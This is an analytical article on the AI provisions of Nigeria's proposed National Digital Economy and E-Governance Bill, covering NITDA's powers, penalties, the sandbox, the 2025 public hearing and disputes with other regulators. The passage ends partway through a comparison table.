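# NITDA's proposed powers over artificial intelligence in Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill

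## NITDA's existing role and the first draft of July 2024

The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill is a proposed Nigerian law on electronic transactions, digital public services and, in its later versions, artificial intelligence (AI). It would make the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the federal body that plans, standardises and regulates information technology, the country's lead regulator of AI. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy published the first draft in July 2024. An 84-section text with a chapter on AI followed in 2025, and in July 2026 the bill's Senate sponsor described a further amended version. The versions differ enough that readers need to know the date of the text a provision comes from.

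Nigeria has no AI statute for the bill to replace. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) describes the current approach as a mixture of strategy documents, general laws and industry-specific rules. The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, for example, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. In June 2025, the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) adopted standards that require a yearly independent check of the AI models financial firms use to combat money laundering.

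### What the 2007 Act lets NITDA do

According to NITDA (2021), the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, approved a national information technology policy in March 2001, and the agency began work the next month. The National Assembly's *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007) later gave it a legal basis. Section 6 makes NITDA responsible for a framework to standardise, monitor and regulate information technology in Nigeria. The agency must also write guidelines for electronic governance, advise public and private bodies, and encourage investment. The Act defines information technology as all forms of technology used to create, store, exchange and use information. This definition easily covers AI, although the Act never mentions it.

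NITDA's enforcement powers are limited compared with its mandate. Its board may make regulations under section 32, and section 17(4) makes it an offence to disregard the agency's guidelines and standards. The general penalty in section 18 is a fine of ₦200,000, a year in prison, or both for a first offence, and a fine of ₦500,000, three years in prison, or both for later offences. The Act does not create a licensing scheme or a power to inspect premises.

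NITDA could already write rules about AI, and a court could in principle punish someone for ignoring them. But Parliament had set no duties for people who build or use AI and no rights for people affected by it. The specific rules were all in documents that NITDA issued under a general mandate, and the fines for breaking them were small. NITDA made fairly modest use of this power. Its guidelines of February 2025, as Buza and Taha report, require federal institutions to get its approval before buying AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more. This requirement does not apply to private developers.

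The government's draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), dated August 2024, calls for an independent "AI Governance Regulatory Body" to oversee a set of national AI principles, check compliance with ethical standards, mediate disputes and review particular uses of AI. The strategy does not name NITDA for the job. It is hard to see how NITDA would qualify as independent, since section 31 of the 2007 Act obliges it to follow the minister's general policy directives.

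### How a bill becomes law, and the bill that failed

A Nigerian bill must pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives. In each chamber, the first reading introduces the bill and the second is a debate on its general principles. A committee then invites memoranda and holds a public hearing, as TechCabal's *FEC considers NITDA bill that seeks to tax and fine Nigerian tech* (2022) explained. The chamber considers the committee's report before the third reading, which is the vote on passage. The House of Representatives' official progress chart, *Bills*, has a column for each of these steps and one for a conference report, which reconciles the two chambers' versions. The president then assents to the bill or refuses, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a refusal. President Bola Tinubu, for example, returned a 2026 bill on the national identity agency because of drafting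 errors and structural inconsistencies, TheNigeriaLawyer reported.

NITDA sought to bring new technology expressly under its authority almost three years before the July 2024 draft. In August 2021 its director-general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, proposed to replace the 2007 Act with a stronger one. Nairametrics' *NITDA's amended bill for Nigeria's tech sector shows more licenses* (2021) listed "emerging technology" and digital services among the subjects that NITDA would regulate. The bill would also have let the agency set licence charges, enter premises, and seize and seal what it found there. An official quoted by National Daily said the purpose was to consolidate NITDA's regulatory powers to include emerging technologies and the digital economy.

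Industry opposed the repeal bill over money as much as over jurisdiction. The 2007 Act already levied one percent of pre-tax profit on larger telecoms, internet, banking, insurance and pension companies, and the new bill would have extended the levy to technology companies generally. TechCabal found that the bill also included fines of ₦30 million and prison terms for operating without a licence. *NBA, Others Kick against Proposed NITDA Bill 2021* (Okonji, 2022) reports that lawyers at a forum in March 2022 complained that the bill duplicated other agencies' powers. An official cited by Daily Trust said that adding the "digital economy" to NITDA's remit would carry the agency into matters that belong exclusively to the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), the telecoms regulator.

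By 2023 the telecom operators' association was calling NITDA a would-be "super regulator". TechCabal's *Amid intense controversy, the NITDA Bill is pushing its way* (2023) also reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, objected to criminal liability for breaching regulations, guidelines and circulars, which it regarded as non-binding. The Senate committee counted 17 of 31 stakeholders in favour, but TechCabal found that three names on the list of supporters were repeats, and one organisation on it said it had never heard of the bill. The Senate passed the bill, but President Muhammadu Buhari left office on 29 May 2023 without signing it, according to the head of the Nigeria Computer Society in *How NCS, ALTON, ATCON, Others Stopped the Passage of NITDA Bill* (Okonji, 2023).

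### The July 2024 draft

The ministry and the two parliamentary committees on information technology made the next attempt, with a bill whose title named a different subject. The Senate gave the bill its first reading on 4 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2024 (SB 498)*. The House followed on 17 July, according to the same tracker's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2024 (HB 1599)*.

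The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2024* (2024) is mostly routine but useful commercial law. Its first 43 sections give electronic contracts, signatures, time stamps and shipping documents the same legal standing as paper, and set out what online sellers must tell their customers. Section 14 has some bearing on AI, though it does not name it, because it makes a contract between two automated systems valid even if no person reviewed it. Sections 44 to 60 cover digital government and require public institutions to set up technology units, follow NITDA's technical standards in their projects and record their equipment in a register that NITDA manages. The draft does not repeal the 2007 Act, and it has none of the licences, levies or search powers that caused the earlier bill to fail.

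The draft mentions AI by name in only one place, the last item of a list in section 54 on how public institutions should deliver digital services. That item, paragraph (l), requires them to use AI "or other emerging technology" in compliance with regulations issued by the "regulatory authority". The draft does not define this term, but it defines "regulatory agency" as NITDA, and the two terms evidently refer to the same body. Section 63(2) requires government procurement to allow for sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which an institution can test a new technology before adopting it.

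Section 63(3) is the more consequential provision, although it mentions neither AI nor private companies. It says NITDA "shall establish regulations on the use and adoption of new and emerging technologies" as they relate to information technology. The draft does not define "emerging technologies", and it sets no procedure for making the regulations and no test for their content. It also does not limit them to the public sector, and the draft as a whole applies to private establishments and individuals conducting digital activities in Nigeria. On a plain reading, NITDA could have regulated a private company's use of AI under this provision. The board's power under section 32 of the 2007 Act may already have allowed this. The draft added larger fines, priority over other regulators, and an express instruction to use that power.

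### The supremacy clause

That priority comes from section 62, the supremacy clause, which works in four steps.

Under subsection (1), the new Act overrides every other law except the Constitution "in all matters relating to digital economy and e-government". The draft defines electronic government but not the digital economy, so it is unclear how far the override extends. It could cover online banking, mobile networks and patient records.

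In industries that already have a regulator, subsection (2) gives NITDA and that regulator concurrent jurisdiction over conduct that affects the digital economy, with NITDA taking precedence. Subsection (3) requires NITDA to negotiate agreements with the other bodies to coordinate their work. If negotiations fail, subsection (4) sends the points of disagreement to the Attorney General, who must advise on where the public interest lies, with the odd condition that this applies "in the case of a large merger".

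If NITDA used section 63(3) to set testing rules for AI models in banks, and the CBN had stricter rules, the CBN would keep its authority over banks, but NITDA's rules would prevail where a bank could not satisfy both. The two agencies would have to negotiate, but NITDA would have little reason to compromise because its rules would prevail even without an agreement. The Attorney General could only give advice, and could not advise on a dispute about AI testing if the words about mergers have any effect.

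Nothing else in the draft concerns mergers. The drafters almost certainly adapted the clause from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act 2018, which divides mergers into small and large ones, and changed the subject and the agency's name but missed this phrase. Sections 104 and 105 of that Act have the same structure as section 62: an override of other laws subject to the Constitution, then concurrent jurisdiction with precedence for the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), then negotiated agreements.

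The borrowing matters because a court has since applied the original. The Federal High Court held that the FCCPC can regulate competition in telecoms even though the Nigerian Communications Act 2003 had reserved the matter for the NCC. Nairametrics' *Court rules FCCPC has power to regulate competition across all sectors* (2025) reports two grounds that would carry over to NITDA: the 2018 Act, as the later law, superseded conflicting parts of the older one, and the result was shared jurisdiction rather than the NCC's removal. Gbahabo and Adegbola of the law firm Templars read the judgment as putting the FCCPC first in a conflict. A court that took the same approach to section 62 would leave the sector regulators in place and put NITDA above them. It would also have to choose between two statutes on online consumer protection that each purport to override all others, and the later-law reasoning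 would favour NITDA.

### The fines and the first objections

Section 61 makes any breach of the Act a crime. Subsection (3) also makes it an offence to disregard NITDA's frameworks, guidelines, regulations, standards, circulars, directives or administrative sanctions. That list is longer than the 2007 Act's "guidelines and standards", and it brings back the feature Meta objected to in 2023. Meta's complaint was too broad in covering regulations, which are binding when an agency makes them under a statutory power. The complaint is stronger against circulars and directives, which an agency can issue with little notice or scrutiny.

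A court must fine a convicted individual at least ₦1 million and a convicted company at least ₦10 million, and the draft sets no maximum. When a company commits an offence, its chief executive is also guilty unless they prove that it happened without their knowledge, consent or connivance. Offences with no penalty of their own have a separate scale, which rises to ₦3 million for individuals and ₦30 million for companies on a second conviction.

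| General penalty | 2007 Act | Repeal bill, as reported in 2022 | July 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, first offence | ₦200,000, one year in prison, or both | ₦3 million, at least one year in prison, or both | At least ₦1 million |
| Company, first offence | ₦200,000 | ₦30 million, plus fines or prison for directors | At least ₦10 million |
| Individual, repeat offence | ₦500,000, three years in prison, or both | No separate scale reported | At least ₦3 million |
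| Company, repeat offence | ₦500,000 | No separate scale reported | At least ₦30 million |

The draft removes imprisonment, and its starting fine for a company is fifty times that of 2007. The ₦30 million figure applies only to offences "where no specific penalty is provided", a limit set by its introductory words, which the ministry's copy prints out of order after section 62. Section 61(3) provides a specific penalty for disregarding a NITDA regulation, so a company that broke an AI rule twice would arguably still face the ₦10 million minimum, though a judge could go higher.

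Lawyers at Olisa Agbakoba Legal, a Nigerian firm, criticised both the fines and the overlap of mandates in October 2024. They called ₦10 million out of proportion to any likely breach and to the salaries of the staff who might have to pay it, and predicted that the government would usually fail to collect, Nairametrics reported. The comparison with salaries is slightly inaccurate, since the ₦10 million minimum applies to organisations and the minimum for individuals is ₦1 million. Their better argument is that when a public institution pays a fine, the money comes out of government revenue and the people responsible lose nothing, so they proposed demotion or dismissal instead. This matters for section 54(l), the draft's only express duty concerning AI, because it binds only public institutions. The lawyers also expected section 62 to cause clashes between NITDA and other agencies with authority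 over digital matters.

A contributor to the news site TheCable objected to the supremacy clause on broader grounds, writing in 2024 that the bill "holds in absolute contempt other existing Acts irrespective of age". The columnist thought the laws at risk included the Cybercrimes Act 2015, the Nigerian Communications Act 2003 and the broadcasting regulator's statute. *Before we get swallowed up in the razzle-dazzle*, a column in TheCable written after the public hearing of 10 November 2025, quotes this earlier criticism and also relays the telecom operators' objections from that hearing. The clause quoted in the 2024 piece matches section 62(1) of the July 2024 draft almost word for word, so the criticism shows how a critic saw that draft and shouldn't be used to infer the wording before lawmakers in November 2025.

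## The powers over AI in the 2025 text

The 2025 text expands the July 2024 draft's few lines on AI into a full chapter. Chapter Five of the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) covers sections 63 to 79, and nearly all of it concerns AI. The National Assembly lists the text as a Senate bill dated November 2025 and sponsored by Senator Afolabi Salisu.

To see how the provisions would work in practice, suppose a foreign company has built a credit-scoring model, which predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, and a Nigerian lender pays to use it on applications made through its phone app. The example is realistic, since 37.5% of the financial technology companies (fintechs) that responded to a CBN survey used AI for credit scoring and risk modelling, according to Nairametrics.

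### Who and what the chapter covers

Section 83 defines an AI system as a computational system, with varying degrees of autonomy, that pursues objectives people have set. It processes data to perceive and interpret its environment, interacts with that environment, and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition lists machine learning, logic-based systems, statistical methods and generative AI as example techniques. It almost certainly covers a credit-scoring model that uses machine learning. Its application is less clear for a scorecard that adds up points for income and repayment history. The scorecard is a statistical method, but a lender could argue that it does not perceive its environment or interact with it.

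An "artificial intelligence agent" is the person or public institution responsible for an AI system, not a piece of software. The term covers anyone, in Nigeria or abroad, who develops, deploys, markets, operates or otherwise makes available an AI system that people use or rely on in Nigeria, or that is meant for use there. The foreign developer and the lender are therefore both AI agents, even if the model runs on servers in another country. The definition does not exempt researchers, small companies, freely published models or the security services.

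A ministry that used the same model to award grants would have the same duties as the lender. The 2025 text drops the July 2024 draft's separate duty on AI in public services because Chapter Five now covers public institutions directly. Public institutions also need NITDA's approval under section 47 for digital projects above a threshold that the agency sets in consultation with the Bureau of Public Procurement.

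NITDA would probably start with the lender, because the rules would be harder to enforce against the developer. Foreign AI agents do not have to register, open an office or appoint a representative in Nigeria, so NITDA would have little leverage over a company with no staff or assets in the country.

### Principles and duties

Section 63 sets seven principles for anyone who develops, deploys or uses an AI system. The system must be fair and non-discriminatory, transparent and explainable, and safe and robust. A specific individual or entity must be accountable for it, and competent people must oversee it. People must be able to contest its decisions and obtain redress. The system must also comply with all other applicable laws, including the data protection statute.

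In the example, the lender would need to explain why the model gave an applicant a low score and offer a way to challenge the result. The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) already requires some of this. Under section 37, a lender can make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract or the applicant consents, but the lender must still let the applicant ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The bill would go further because its principles also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

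Section 64 adds eleven duties for AI agents. They must manage risks and assess impacts, keep records that would allow an independent audit, and take steps to detect and reduce discrimination. They must tell users and affected people what the system does, what its limits are and whom to contact about it. If a system may pose significant risks to people's rights, agents must allow for human oversight or intervention. They must also cooperate with NITDA and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) and comply with any further duties that NITDA adds by regulation.

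Section 64(1)(a) requires "impact assessment measures", and section 67(c) allows NITDA to demand an assessment, but neither provision mentions human rights or requires anyone to publish the results. Accountability Lab Nigeria's *Urgent Call for Further Consultation and Review* (2025), a joint letter from civil society groups, is therefore only partly right to criticise the AI sections for not requiring human-rights or algorithmic impact assessments.

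Section 64(2) scales the eleven duties to the system's level of risk, its stage of development, and the agent's technical and economic capacity. A small lender could therefore do less testing than a large bank that uses the same model, although a wrong score would hurt a borrower just as much. The principles in section 63 are not scaled this way. Every lender "shall ensure" that its model is fair and explainable, and NITDA can penalise a breach of either section. NITDA would probably apply the principles proportionately, but the text does not clearly oblige it to do so until it has classified systems by risk.

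The bill also does not divide the duties between the developer and the lender. The developer knows what data it used to train the model, while the lender knows which borrowers repaid and deals with the applicants. A proper test for discrimination may need information from both. NITDA can allocate responsibilities once it has created risk classes. Until then, both companies have all eleven duties and would have to divide the work by contract.

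Section 63(2) lets NITDA "amend, alter, revise, or expand" the seven principles by regulation. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII clause, meaning a power to change an Act of Parliament without going back to Parliament. NITDA could add a principle, or weaken the one on explaining decisions, without the Minister's approval.

### Risk classes

NITDA needs the Minister's approval to classify AI by risk. Section 65 allows it to do so by regulation and lists eight factors for it to consider.

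| Factor | How it might apply to the scoring model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and context of use | The score helps decide who can borrow |
| Nature, scope and extent of use | The number of lenders and applicants involved |
| Likelihood and severity of harm | Wrongful refusals, or loans that people cannot repay |
| Reversibility of the effects on people's rights | A lender can reconsider a refusal, but perhaps too late for the applicant |
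| Autonomy and scope for human oversight | Whether a loan officer reviews the scores |
| The agent's control over the system | Low for a lender that cannot inspect or change the model |
| The agent's capacity to reduce risks | Whether the lender can test the scores and correct errors |
| Groups affected, especially vulnerable ones | First-time borrowers with little financial history |

Most of these factors suggest that credit scoring would fall into a fairly high class, but NITDA and the Minister would decide. The 2025 text does not list any high-risk uses or ban any use of AI. Techpoint Africa reported that the bill explicitly names credit scoring as high-risk, but this version does not. *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, by the policy analyst Adaramola, correctly describes classification as a matter for later regulations.

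The bill sets no deadline for NITDA to create the classes and no grace period for AI systems already in use. The principles and duties would apply as soon as the Act took effect, so the lender might have to judge its own level of risk without knowing whether NITDA would later agree. The digital rights group DigiCivic (2025) also objected that the public has no guaranteed role in the classification.

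### Inspections, audits and suspensions

Section 66 makes NITDA responsible for monitoring compliance and assessing AI risks across the country. NITDA must accredit independent AI auditors and carry out inspections, audits and investigations. It must also educate the public, consult the industry about new developments, and support training. A final paragraph lets NITDA do anything it considers incidental to these functions.

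Section 67 sets out the specific powers. NITDA may request information and documents from AI agents and "other relevant parties", issue warnings, and require audits and impact assessments. It may also order corrective measures, impose administrative sanctions, and make regulations for the safe, ethical and lawful use of AI. In the example, it could ask the lender for refusal rates by region, ask the developer for its test results, and require an accredited auditor to check both.

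Refusing to hand over the documents would breach the duty to cooperate, but it would not be a crime under Chapter Five, which, unlike the July 2024 draft, contains no criminal offences. However, the 2025 text leaves the 2007 Act in place, so the older offence of disregarding NITDA's guidelines could still apply to guidelines on AI. It is also unclear whether an inspector could enter the lender's office without its consent, because the AI chapter does not mention entry or warrants. The *Nigeria Data Protection Act*, by contrast, requires the NDPC to obtain a judge's warrant before it searches premises.

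NITDA's strongest power is in section 67(d), which lets it suspend activities involving AI systems that pose "imminent or serious risks". Because either kind of risk is enough, NITDA could act on a serious risk even if the harm were years away, or on an imminent risk of fairly minor harm. It does not have to complete an investigation first, give written reasons or set an end date. If it suspended the developer's model rather than one lender's use of it, every Nigerian lender that relied on the model would have to stop using it at once.

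NITDA would have to act quickly to prevent harm, so it makes sense to allow a suspension before a full investigation. The text requires no later step, which is harder to defend. A cease-and-desist order from the NDPC must be in writing, identify the provisions violated, set a period for fixing the violations and mention the right to judicial review. The drafters could have required the same of NITDA within a few days of a suspension.

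### Enforcement orders and penalties

NITDA must investigate before it makes an enforcement order under section 68. If it is satisfied that an AI agent has violated the Act or any rules made under it, it may make "any appropriate enforcement order", including one requiring the agent to remedy the violation, compensate people who suffered harm, surrender the profits it made, or pay a penalty.

The maximum penalty is the higher of ₦10 million and 2% of the agent's gross revenue from Nigeria in the previous financial year. If *R* is that revenue, the maximum is:

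max(₦10 million, 0.02 × *R*)

The two limits are equal at a revenue of ₦500 million, where 0.02 × *R* is ₦10 million. The maximum is ₦10 million below that revenue and rises with revenue above it.

| Annual gross revenue from Nigeria | 2% of revenue | Maximum penalty | Maximum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₦100 million | ₦2 million | ₦10 million | 10% |
| ₦500 million | ₦10 million | ₦10 million | 2% |
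| ₦50 billion | ₦1 billion | ₦1 billion | 2% |

The formula is hardest on small companies relative to their size. It could also produce oddly unequal fines in the example. If the lender earned ₦50 billion a year and the developer earned ₦100 million from Nigerian customers, NITDA could fine the lender up to ₦1 billion and the developer only ₦10 million for the same biased model. The developer's revenue in other countries would not count.

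The maximum fine depends only on revenue. Adaramola wrote that the size of the fine would depend on the severity of the breach, and NITDA could take severity into account when setting a fine below the maximum. The 2025 text sets a maximum, whereas the ₦10 million in the July 2024 draft was the minimum fine for a company. The maximum does not apply to compensation or surrendered profits, and the 2025 text does not specify whether NITDA could impose a separate penalty for each violation.

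The drafters appear to have adapted section 68 from section 48 of the data protection statute, which has the same four kinds of order and the same figures of ₦10 million and 2%. They left out several of its safeguards. Under that statute, the NDPC must consider seven factors when it sets a sanction, including the gravity of the breach, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated, and must inform the company of its decision in writing. For companies that are not "of major importance", the fixed amount in the formula is ₦2 million. A small lender with revenue of ₦100 million could therefore face a maximum of ₦2 million from the NDPC and ₦10 million from NITDA.

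The lender might face both penalties for the same conduct. Section 63 requires AI systems to comply with the data protection statute, so a breach of that statute is also a breach of the bill. If the model misused applicants' personal data, the NDPC and NITDA could each seek up to 2% of the lender's revenue. The bill has no rule against double penalties, although a court might well regard the second as excessive.

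Section 68(3) separately makes AI agents liable in court for "material and moral damages" caused by the development or use of AI. Moral damages usually means compensation for harm such as distress or loss of reputation. The subsection does not require the claimant to prove negligence or a breach of the Act. By contrast, someone who sues under the data protection statute must show a violation, and section 23 of the bill bases the liability of digital-signature providers on intention or negligence. On a literal reading, a refused applicant could therefore sue the lender or the developer over a harmful score even if both had followed every rule. I expect companies to contest that reading, and a court may well want clearer wording before it imposes liability without fault.

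DigiCivic warned that people refused a loan by an automated system might lack an accessible remedy. The bill provides for compensation orders and court claims, so the problem is mainly access. It gives refused applicants no express right to complain to NITDA and does not require NITDA to set up a complaints unit. The data protection statute provides for both the right and the unit.

### The sandbox

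Sections 70 to 77 extend the sandbox idea from government procurement to AI products generally, and add "operational testbeds", which the bill does not define. NITDA must set up the framework with the relevant sector regulators. It must give priority to applicants that fit at least one of four categories: Nigerian start-ups and smaller businesses, or ventures with significant local ownership or operations; companies that do research or build technical skills in Nigeria; projects that serve disadvantaged groups or address domestic problems; and ideas that could spread more widely. The foreign developer might struggle to qualify for priority alone. The lender would have a better chance, particularly if it planned to use the model to reach people without bank accounts, because the bill lists financial inclusion among the domestic problems.

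A participant can receive "regulatory flexibility status", which exempts it from specific requirements or modifies them. It must still comply with fundamental obligations on safety, data protection, consumer rights and national security. When the test ends, it must comply fully, apply for any necessary authorisation or stop. NITDA may then accept the test results as evidence of compliance and help the participant through a faster licensing process. The mention of licensing is slightly puzzling because Chapter Five does not create an AI licence. It may refer to other regulators' licences or to a scheme that NITDA would create by regulation.

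The conditions would be demanding for a lender. Participants must report regularly on performance, incidents and complaints, and section 76 requires them to ensure that testing causes no material harm or financial loss to users or the public. Some borrowers will always default, and some will pay fees on loans they should not have received, so a strict application of section 76 would make it almost impossible to test a lending model on real customers.

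NITDA can end a test if the participant breaks the rules, conceals important facts or makes too little progress, or if the system poses a material risk. When it suspends or revokes the flexibility status, it must give written grounds and let the participant respond. A company that sells the same product on the open market has no equivalent protection against a suspension under section 67(d).

The 2025 text gives NITDA no comparable role in regulating other new technologies. Section 78 makes "the Federal Government" responsible for a framework on emerging technologies other than AI, such as blockchain, quantum computing and advanced robotics, and does not name an agency. The July 2024 draft gave this rule-making power to NITDA. The government could still choose NITDA to develop the framework, and a robot controlled by AI would come under Chapter Five anyway.

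### Checks on NITDA

The checks on NITDA's rule-making are weak. Under section 81, it "may" publish draft regulations and invite comments, so consultation is optional. It must publish the final rules in the official gazette but need not submit them to the National Assembly. The data protection statute also makes consultation optional, but it is a poor precedent for the AI chapter because that chapter leaves the risk classes, the details of the sandbox and even the wording of the principles to regulations.

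The Minister has more control. The Minister approves the risk classes, and section 82 keeps the 2007 Act's rule that NITDA must follow the Minister's general policy directives. Under section 69, the Minister also publishes an annual report, on NITDA's recommendation, that evaluates compliance, assesses AI's effects on different sectors and suggests legal and technical improvements. These provisions make NITDA accountable to the government of the day, which is a major user of AI. If a ministry's grant-scoring model proved discriminatory, NITDA would have to investigate another part of the same government, and the Minister would publish the report on compliance.

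The text provides no special route of appeal against NITDA's AI decisions. The lender could ask the Federal High Court for judicial review under the general law, and could rely on the constitutional right to a fair hearing. But judicial review mainly concerns whether a decision was lawful, so the court would not normally decide for itself whether the model was dangerous. The data protection statute, by contrast, gives companies an express right to judicial review, with a 30-day deadline.

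The 2025 text also drops the supremacy clause of the July 2024 draft. It takes priority over other laws in only two narrow provisions: section 12, on the liability of internet intermediaries, and section 14, on competition and consumer law in electronic contracts. Neither affects NITDA's powers over AI. Apart from the sandbox provisions and the duty on AI agents to cooperate with the NDPC, Chapter Five does not explain how NITDA should work with sector regulators.

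This would leave the lender with several regulators and no clear rule about which one prevails. The CBN supervises banks and other financial institutions, and the NDPC enforces the rules on personal data. Digital lenders must also register with the FCCPC, whose 2025 regulations require lenders to be transparent about how they set interest rates, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Credit Scores*. The NDPC and the FCCPC each have a statute that overrides inconsistent laws in its field. The 2025 text has no similar clause for NITDA, so NITDA might have to defer to them on personal data and consumer protection, although it could argue that the bill should prevail as the later law.

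The outcome of a conflict with the CBN would be harder to predict. The bill would again be the later law, but courts often prefer a specific law to a general one, and while the bill is more specific about AI, banking law is more specific about lenders. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 the Senate passed another bill, which would let the CBN designate major fintechs as systemically important and supervise them more closely. If that bill became law after the AI chapter, the CBN could claim to have both the later law and the more specific one.

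## The public hearing of November 2025 and the arguments over NITDA's powers

The National Assembly's committees on information technology held a one-day joint hearing on the bill in Abuja on 10 November 2025. The committees' chairmen, Senator Shuaib Afolabi Salisu and Representative Adedeji Stanley Olajide, sponsored the bill. PRNigeria's *Stakeholders Support E-Governance Push, Seek Institutional Clarity* (2025) lists the NCC, the NDPC and the Association of Licensed Telecommunications Operators of Nigeria (ALTON) among those present. Bosun Tijani, the Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, called AI a strategic tool for raising productivity. NITDA's director-general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, said AI could, for example, give farmers current information on weather and good practice.

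Salisu and Olajide promised that both chambers would pass the bill that week, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance* (2025). TechCabal's *NITDA emerges as Nigeria’s digital super-regulator under new bill* reported that Tijani looked forward to celebrating the president's signature by the end of the week, but allAfrica's *Tinubu Will Sign Landmark Digital Bill Into Law This Month* (2025) gave the end of the month. Either date left little time to address objections to the 84-section bill.

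### Which text the committees had

The committees almost certainly considered the 2025 text rather than the July 2024 draft. Salisu's official notice of the hearing called it the 2025 bill, according to Economic Confidential's *Finally, NASS Holds Public Hearing on Landmark Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill* (2025). ALTON's submission is better evidence, because it objected to section 82, on ministerial directives, and the July 2024 draft ends at section 63. The next day, civil society groups wrote to the sponsors about section 46, on data exchange, and sections 63 to 77, on AI, which also match the numbering of the 2025 text.

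TechCabal, however, described provisions from the older draft: a section 62 that gives NITDA's rules precedence, referral of disputes to the Attorney General, and company fines of up to ₦30 million. In the 2025 text, section 62 is about information security in public institutions. One BusinessDay article cited both the old section 62 and the new section 82. Both outlets also quoted section 62 with the wording that the Act "shall prevail", but the word in the July 2024 draft is "override". They may have seen an intermediate draft, or one may have repeated the other's paraphrase.

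Critics who said the bill would place NITDA above every other regulator were attacking a clause that the 2025 text had already dropped. But the drafters had removed all of the old section 62, which also required NITDA to negotiate agreements with other regulators. The complaint about supremacy therefore no longer applies to the 2025 text, while the complaint about coordination is stronger.

### The case for one lead regulator

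Supporters argued that too many agencies already regulate the same technology. A telecoms executive told TechCabal anonymously that agencies with similar functions should merge because the technologies are converging. TechCabal counted roughly nine relevant regulators. That count includes Galaxy Backbone, which manages government infrastructure, and the state satellite company, though neither is a regulator. It also leaves out the CBN.

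The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, had recently found that NITDA and the NCC shared responsibilities for industry policy, data protection and content regulation, according to *National Digital Economy Bill may cause regulatory overlap in ICT sector* (Akintaro, 2025).

The case for a lead agency is stronger for AI than for digital regulation generally. A bank's credit model, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a phone company's fraud detector all need testing for errors and bias. If NITDA accredited auditors and set common testing methods, the other regulators would not each need to recruit the same scarce specialists. A developer that sold to all three industries could also keep one set of records.

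The 2025 text would make NITDA the lead regulator but not the only one. It merges no agencies and takes no powers away from the NCC, the CBN or the NDPC. Basil Udotai, a technology policy specialist who once worked in the Office of the National Security Adviser, raised the lack of consolidation as a problem on the day of the hearing. ITREALMS's *Udotai slams Digital Economy Bill* (2025) reports that he wanted Parliament to pause the bill and first reorganise the NCC, the National Broadcasting Commission and NITDA, since voice, video and data now travel over the same networks. He cited Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority as examples of consolidation.

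Udotai is right that the bill leaves the existing agencies in place, but a merger would solve only part of the problem. The UK still has separate regulators for data protection, competition and finance, and a merged Nigerian communications regulator would still have to share oversight of AI in lending with the CBN. Reorganising three agencies could also take years, during which Nigeria would have no general duties for companies that build or use AI.

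Udotai also called it unconstitutional to punish people for disobeying future directives when the Act does not define the offence. This objection applies to section 61(3) of the July 2024 draft. Section 36(12) of the Constitution requires a written law to define each crime, but written law includes subsidiary legislation, so the objection is weak against formal regulations, though stronger against circulars. It mostly does not apply to the 2025 text, because the AI chapter creates no crimes, although the 2007 Act's offence of ignoring NITDA's guidelines would remain.

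The Network of Advocates for Digital Reporting, a Nigerian media group, proposed adding the bill's new ideas to existing legislation instead of passing a separate Act, a less drastic option than a merger. Its legal adviser, Yunus AbdulSalam, warned that duplicated functions would raise compliance costs and cause disputes between institutions. PRNigeria reported that Salisu replied that the bill would improve public services, transparency and the ease of doing business. Those benefits are reasons to pass a bill, but they do not address the concern about duplication. AbdulSalam's approach would put NITDA's powers in one place, but the National Assembly would still need to define where those powers end and where other agencies' powers under other statutes begin.

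### ALTON and the boundary with the NCC

ALTON supported the bill's aims but feared that its members would have two regulators for the same activity. According to ITPulse, the association had made a similar complaint to the Senate committee in January 2023, saying that an earlier NITDA bill covered work the NCC already did. ALTON's chairman, Gbenga Adebayo, told BusinessDay that members had invested more than $70 billion in Nigerian networks since 2001 and that investors wanted clearly separated regulatory functions.

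The 2025 text gives NITDA no control over spectrum, call tariffs or connections between networks. The overlap would arise when an operator used AI, for example to route traffic. If NITDA judged the system a serious risk, it could suspend it without consulting the NCC, even though the NCC would know more about whether switching it off might cause an outage. This is a good reason to give the NCC a formal role, but a weaker reason to exempt operators from the general rules, because their customers can suffer from biased or unexplained decisions just as a bank's can.

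Adebayo proposed that NITDA lead on digital policy, e-governance and standards while the NCC kept telecoms networks, infrastructure and "digital services". The term "digital services" is too broad to settle the boundary, since it could include a chatbot or a lending app. In another statement, quoted in *ALTON Calls for Clearer Regulatory Boundaries in Nigeria’s Digital Economy Bill* (Oluka, 2025), Adebayo mentioned only networks and infrastructure, which would be a much clearer line. allAfrica reported that the NCC expressed support for the bill at the hearing. But the NCC answers to the same ministry that was promoting the bill, so its public support is weak evidence of whether its staff were worried.

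ALTON wanted NITDA to give policy guidance on AI and leave technical regulation to others, but reports differ on who the others would be. According to allAfrica's *Telecom Operators Raise Concern Over Digital Economy Bill* (2025), the NCC would keep technical regulation, while TechCabal described it as a job for sector regulators such as the NCC. TechCabal's version is far more sensible, because a telecoms regulator has no obvious expertise in credit scoring or medical diagnosis.

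ALTON said the UK, India and the EU all use its dual structure, but the comparison is only partly accurate:

| Jurisdiction | How it regulates AI | Does it support ALTON? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The government sets policy and existing regulators apply it in their own fields | Yes, if several sector regulators share the technical work |
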